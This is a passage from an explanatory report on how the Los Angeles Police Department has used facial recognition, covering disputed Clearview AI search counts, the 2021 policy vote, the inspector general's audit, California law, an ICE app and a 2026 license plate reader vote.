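BuzzFeed News and the inspector general reported very different amounts of Clearview use. The LAPD's first estimate was lower still.

| Account | People | Searches | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed News, November 2020 | More than 25 who ran searches | Nearly 475 in about three months | Documents its reporters reviewed |
| Frank, in Governing, November 2020 | 2 investigators, plus others who had "tinkered" | 2 instances in investigations | The LAPD's early inquiries |
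| Inspector general, December 2022 | 15 with access, of whom 8 used it | 18 "Department-related" searches | The LAPD's own inquiry |

The documents behind the higher count covered three months beginning at the end of 2019. BuzzFeed News did not explain in its article where they came from. By its figures, each user ran an average of up to 19 searches, compared with about two by the LAPD's figures.

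The lower count came from a project that the LAPD started within days of the BuzzFeed inquiry. An unnamed LAPD source told the Times that the department was asking detectives whether they had used outside software, how, and in which cases. That method depends on detectives remembering searches from a year earlier and admitting to them. Some officers whom BuzzFeed News had named to the department denied using Clearview. The inspector general relied on what the LAPD provided and did not mention the BuzzFeed count.

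The search counts may differ partly because the inspector general included only the 18 searches related to police work, while BuzzFeed News's total of 475 may include officers trying the software on themselves or their friends. For that to explain the whole gap, more than 450 of the 475 searches would have to be unrelated to police work. It also cannot explain the difference in the number of people. The inspector general's figure of 15 includes everyone who received access, whether or not they used it, yet it is at least ten lower than the number of people BuzzFeed News counted as running searches.

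Clearview's logs might establish how many accounts there were, but they might not show which searches were police work. The company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told BuzzFeed News in November 2020 that each search "is now" labeled with a case number and type of crime, which suggests that earlier searches were not. No one has publicly reconciled the two counts. The higher one is probably closer to the total number of searches because it came from documents rather than officers' recollections, but neither is a reliable count of the cases in which Clearview made a difference.

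The inspector general also gave an incomplete account of the timing, dating the department's discovery of Clearview use to November 2020. Rubenstein had answered questions about the detective's test in September, so the LAPD knew of at least one user two months before it began looking for others.

### Outside systems since 2020

All known Clearview searches by LAPD employees came to light in 2020, and no later case has become public. This offers limited reassurance, because the earlier use became public only because journalists obtained records. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Los Angeles Police Department* entry on facial recognition lists only DataWorks Plus, the county system's vendor.

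LAPD officers are authorized to use the county's vendor to search the mugshot systems of other California counties, including Riverside and San Bernardino. The inspector general found six such searches in the second quarter of 2021.

A federal system could widen that access much further. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has planned to give local police a facial recognition app that immigration agents use. The plan is not evidence that the LAPD has the app. The 2020 notice's ban on commercial services would not cover a government app, but officers would still lack permission to use it because the notice authorized only the county system.

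## The demand for a facial recognition ban and the policy adopted instead

On December 8, 2020, less than a month after the LAPD barred its employees from using Clearview AI, Chief Moore asked the Police Commission to approve a facial recognition policy. Six days later, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sent a letter demanding that the commissioners reject the policy, ban the LAPD from using facial recognition, and investigate how past searches had affected residents.

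At first only three other groups signed: Black Lives Matter – Los Angeles, LA CAN and White People for Black Lives. The list later grew to more than 60, including fairly mainstream organizations such as the League of Women Voters of Los Angeles, the city's teachers' union and the ACLU of Southern California, according to Knock LA's *Open Letter*.

The coalition wanted a ban on face surveillance, not a stricter policy. "No rules, reporting, transparency, or criteria can make the use of face surveillance acceptable," it wrote, comparing the ban to those on chemical and biological weapons. It predicted that police would otherwise end up monitoring the face of everyone who moved around in public. In its factsheet on facial recognition, it supported its case by listing rules the LAPD had allegedly broken, including unauthorized searches in nearly a quarter of the stops covered by an October 2020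 audit. Such a history is a good reason to doubt that officers will obey a policy, but it is weaker evidence that a tool for searching mugshots will turn into live monitoring of crowds.

A ban was a realistic demand at the time. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Boston, Portland in Oregon and Portland in Maine had all banned police use of facial recognition since May 2019. Milwaukee's police followed in February 2026, at least for now, according to *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026). But the coalition overstated technology companies' commitments when it wrote that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM would stop selling to police. Courthouse News noted that Amazon had announced only a one-year pause.

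### The evidence from Detroit, NIST and MIT

The letter said that Detroit's police chief, James Craig, had admitted the facial recognition system there "is wrong about approximately 96% of people it identifies." Detroit's police used the same vendor as Los Angeles County, DataWorks Plus. Craig's figure was a rough estimate, not a test result. He gave it in June 2020 to describe what would happen if detectives relied on the software alone, which Detroit's policy did not allow.

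The figure is also less damning than it sounds, because most of the faces a search returns are expected to be wrong. If the county system lists 250 candidates and one is the right person, 99.6 percent of the candidates are wrong even though the search worked. Craig's remark still shows how much depends on the detective who reads the list.

The wrongful arrests are much better evidence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop, after a search matched a poor-quality still from the shop's video to his driver's license photo. They had also arrested Michael Oliver, another Black man, after a false match. In Williams's case, detectives sought confirmation by showing a photo lineup to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and the contractor picked Williams. The coalition inferred that similar cases had "likely" occurred in Los Angeles,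 but it offered no example.

The coalition also cited a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition algorithms. According to the letter, false identifications by commercial systems were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian people as for white people. NIST reported differences of that size for many algorithms in one-to-one comparisons, such as unlocking a phone by face. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Definitions and Terms as Defined by LACRIS* describes the county system's comparison as "one-to-many." In one-to-many searches, NIST found more false positives for Black women, but some algorithms had no measurable racial gap. The study supports the coalition's concern about bias but doesn't show how large the bias is in Los Angeles.

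NIST's later tests found far fewer errors among the best algorithms, although false match rates still varied with sex, age and region of birth, much more for some algorithms than for others. New York's police department amended its policy in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology," according to its *Facial Recognition* (2026). Neither the tests nor the department's statement establishes how well the county's version works on the blurry stills that detectives often have.

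The letter's last statistic is the least relevant. The coalition cited error rates of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women from *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by researchers at MIT and Stanford. The study tested whether software could tell if a face was male or female. Mistaking a woman for a man is a real error that reveals a problem with the photos used to train the software, but it is different from mistaking her for another person.

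The coalition opposed even accurate facial recognition, so none of these corrections would have changed its position. Mohammad Tajsar, an attorney at the ACLU of Southern California, similarly told the commissioners that the technology would still violate the rights of people in heavily policed neighborhoods even if developers eliminated racial and gender bias.

### Moore's case and the January 2021 vote

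Moore compared the county system to the books of mugshots that detectives used to page through. He called it an efficient way to do what would otherwise be "a human, manual process," according to Government Technology's *LAPD Commission OKs Detectives to Use Facial Recognition*. He said it had helped solve murders and was much narrower than Clearview AI.

He also argued that the courts would guard against mistakes. According to ABC7, he told the commissioners that photo comparisons and eyewitness testimony both face rigorous challenge in court and often need independent evidence to support them. Liz Rhodes, who directed the department's office of constitutional policing, called the technology "nothing but a lead."

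Moore's comparison with mug books fairly describes what detectives do, but no detective could have looked through nine million faces in a book. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, and more likely to contain a stranger who looks very much like them. Courts are also a late safeguard, because someone wrongly arrested may spend time in jail before a judge hears any evidence.

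The commissioners approved the policy 4–0 on January 12, 2021, with Maria Lou Calanche absent. They had received 943 public responses, of which 931 included letters of opposition. That count reflects how well opponents organized and doesn't measure what residents in general thought. Knock LA's version of the letter, for example, linked to a tool for sending comments to the commission. Dozens of activists also joined the video meeting to call for a ban.

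Eileen Decker, the commission's president, said she had reviewed other cities' concerns and that none of those cities had the LAPD's oversight measures. The commissioners added a requirement that the inspector general help develop a "strong oversight system." Decker wanted audits to show whether the technology reduced crime or wrongly identified people, and said the commission would "have to revisit" the policy if the data showed misuse.

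### What the policy permits, forbids and records

Under the 2021 policy, trained investigators may search the county mugshot system to investigate a crime, to reduce an imminent threat to life, or to identify someone who cannot identify themselves, such as an unconscious or dead person. They may use any lawfully gathered image that the policy does not specifically exclude. Courthouse News reported that the policy excluded security camera footage, but the policy allows photos and videos from third parties, and security camera footage is one of the main sources of the images detectives search with.

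The excluded images are sketches and any image from a body camera, a patrol car camera or a device an officer carries, including a phone. Officers may not use any other facial recognition system, run searches for outside agencies, or use the technology in internal personnel investigations. They may adjust an image's contrast but may not add or replace a feature, such as a hidden eye. They must disclose any enhancement in court. The policy does not require them to disclose the search itself, so a defendant might never learn that the case began with one.

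After each search, the investigator must record who ran it, whether it was for a lead or a lineup, and whether the photo was believed to show a suspect, a witness or a victim. The investigator also ticks one or more of seven possible results. Anyone who fails to keep these records may lose access to the system. The Detective Bureau must inspect the records twice a year.

### The inspector general's tests

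The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General published its review on December 13, 2022. It randomly sampled 77 of the 380 searches that LAPD employees ran in the second quarter of 2021, then added all six searches of other counties' mugshot systems. Those 83 searches involved 39 users.

The inspector general ran nine tests, and the LAPD scored 100 percent on eight of them. On the ninth, which checked whether each search had a form, it scored 93 percent, with forms for 77 of 83 searches. Five of the six missing forms belonged to one employee on injury leave, who completed them later. The LAPD scored 100 percent on every test the inspector general repeated on a further sample of 25 searches from the fourth quarter.

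These are good results, but six of the nine tests checked only whether an existing form contained a particular entry, such as the date, the purpose or the result. A form could therefore pass even if the result written on it was wrong.

More importantly, the inspector general could not tell whether officers had searched with body camera footage, which both the policy and state law prohibited at the time, because the forms did not record where images came from. The inspector general also could not verify any of the results, because detectives could tick "led to additional investigation" without explaining what the investigation was or what it found. The conclusion that employees "were complying" with the policy therefore holds only for the parts of the policy on which records were kept.

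The LAPD's own, broader inspection covered all 380 searches and found 30 with no record. Two employees temporarily lost access as a result. The inspection also found a software fault that saved only one form per case, so a second search erased the record of the first. The department had fixed the fault by June 2022.

### Why 55 percent is not an accuracy rate

In 2021, detectives recorded 1,949 results in 1,356 cases. The inspector general counted 1,079 of the results, or 55 percent, as positive.

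| Result recorded by the detective | Number in 2021 | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Led to additional investigation | 468 | Positive |
| Assisted in identifying a suspect | 391 | Positive |
| Photo lineup could be completed | 201 | Positive |
| Assisted in identifying a victim | 10 | Positive |
| Assisted in identifying a witness | 9 | Positive |
| No fruitful comparison | 614 | Negative |
| Unable to help with a lineup | 256 | Negative |

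The table's 55 percent figure does not measure how often the software is right. If a detective follows up on a candidate and learns that the person was in another state when the crime happened, the detective can truthfully record that the search led to additional investigation, and the false match counts as a positive result. A completed lineup is no better as evidence of accuracy, because the system may only have supplied enough similar faces to fill it.

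Negative results can mislead in the other direction. When the right person is not in the database, finding nobody is the correct outcome.

The 391 results that helped identify a suspect are closer to what most people would call success. They make up 20 percent of all results and correspond to at most 29 percent of the cases. But the detectives themselves judged whether a result had helped, and the forms do not show whether the suspect was the right person.

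The categories are also hard to interpret. In the second quarter, the LAPD counted only 16 cases where the search was for a lineup, but detectives recorded 153 lineup results. Some detectives may have searched for a lead and then built a lineup around the candidate they found, while others may have selected the wrong category.

The inspector general found no procedure for tracking how often a match led police to the wrong person, which the LAPD would need to know to calculate an error rate. He also told the commission's president that he knew of no way to analyze the demographics of people the software had wrongly identified, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD has compliance issues; other departments move ahead with facial recognition*. Almost two years after Decker had asked whether the system wrongly identified people, the department could not answer. The lack of known wrongful arrests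 is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

The inspector general made six recommendations:

1. Enter search records digitally whenever possible, so that auditors can find them.
2. Record the source, place, date and time of each image.
3. Describe the person in the image, including perceived race, gender and age.
4. Explain each result and the evidence that corroborated a match.
5. Track every encounter, detention or arrest that was based even partly on a false match.
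6. Have investigators sign a statement that they understand the policy, and block the websites of other known facial recognition vendors.

The fifth is the most important, because it would produce the number neither side has. It is unclear whether the LAPD has carried out any of the six. The form reproduced in the review already had a line for comments, but detectives did not have to fill it in.

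### California law after the body camera ban

California's main restriction on police facial recognition was Assembly Bill 1215, a 2019 law that barred officers from using the technology on footage from body cameras and other cameras they carried. It took effect in January 2020 and expired on January 1, 2023. The LAPD's 2021 policy separately bans the same use and sets no end date, so that ban did not expire with the state law. In Los Angeles, the protection now depends on a policy that the Police Commission can vote to change.

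State legislators have since tried to regulate the technology more broadly. Assembly Bill 1814, which failed in a state Senate committee in August 2024, was the third bill in five years that would have authorized government use of facial recognition. It would have barred police from arresting anyone based only on a match, which is essentially the LAPD's rule. The ACLU opposed the bill, and Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) wrote in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* that its failure left the technology in a "legal grey area."

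They also made the best argument against Moore's position. They wrote that almost all the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition happened in places that already required corroboration. Police can satisfy that requirement by putting a lookalike in a photo lineup, as they did with Williams. These cases show that a rule like the LAPD's needs to specify what counts as corroboration, and the 2021 policy lists witness lineups as one acceptable form of further investigation. The cases don't prove that corroboration rules are useless, since nobody counts the wrongful arrests the rules prevent.

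### The federal app for local police

In June 2026, a federal plan raised the possibility of a much larger system. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) intends to give local police an app that scans a person's face and compares it with more than 250 million government records, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). The app displays either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a code the officer can use to get more information from the agency. The government would keep every photo, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, and officers would not have to notify the people they scanned, as Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reported.

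The number of police who have the app is uncertain. The government's privacy document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, but also describes the project as in development. Anderson reported that the date suggests police are already using it.

The LAPD is unlikely to be among them. The app is for agencies in the 287(g) program, which gives local officers some immigration enforcement powers. California is one of nine states that ban such partnerships, according to Bolts' *Maryland, New Mexico Become Latest Blue States to Ban Local Contracts*. One California sheriff who had signed an agreement revoked his signature and said he might seek changes to make it legal, American Community Media reported. The 2021 policy would also forbid LAPD officers to use the app. Neither rule stops federal agents from scanning faces in Los Angeles with their own app.

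### The 2026 vote on license plate readers

The coalition put much of its effort in 2026 into opposing license plate readers, which the LAPD says do not use facial recognition. It sued in May for records about the company Flock Safety, obtained the department's contract, and raised the issue at the Police Commission week after week, according to Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*. The LAPD suspended work with Flock in July. Knock LA gave the coalition much of the credit, while the department cited a dispute over who owned the data. In September the commissioners approved a free three-month trial of 30 cameras from another company, Axon. Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez led an attempt to veto the trial, though the coalition's role in that effort is unclear. On October 27 the City Council voted 9–6 for the veto, one vote short of the ten needed, and the trial went ahead,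 according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026).
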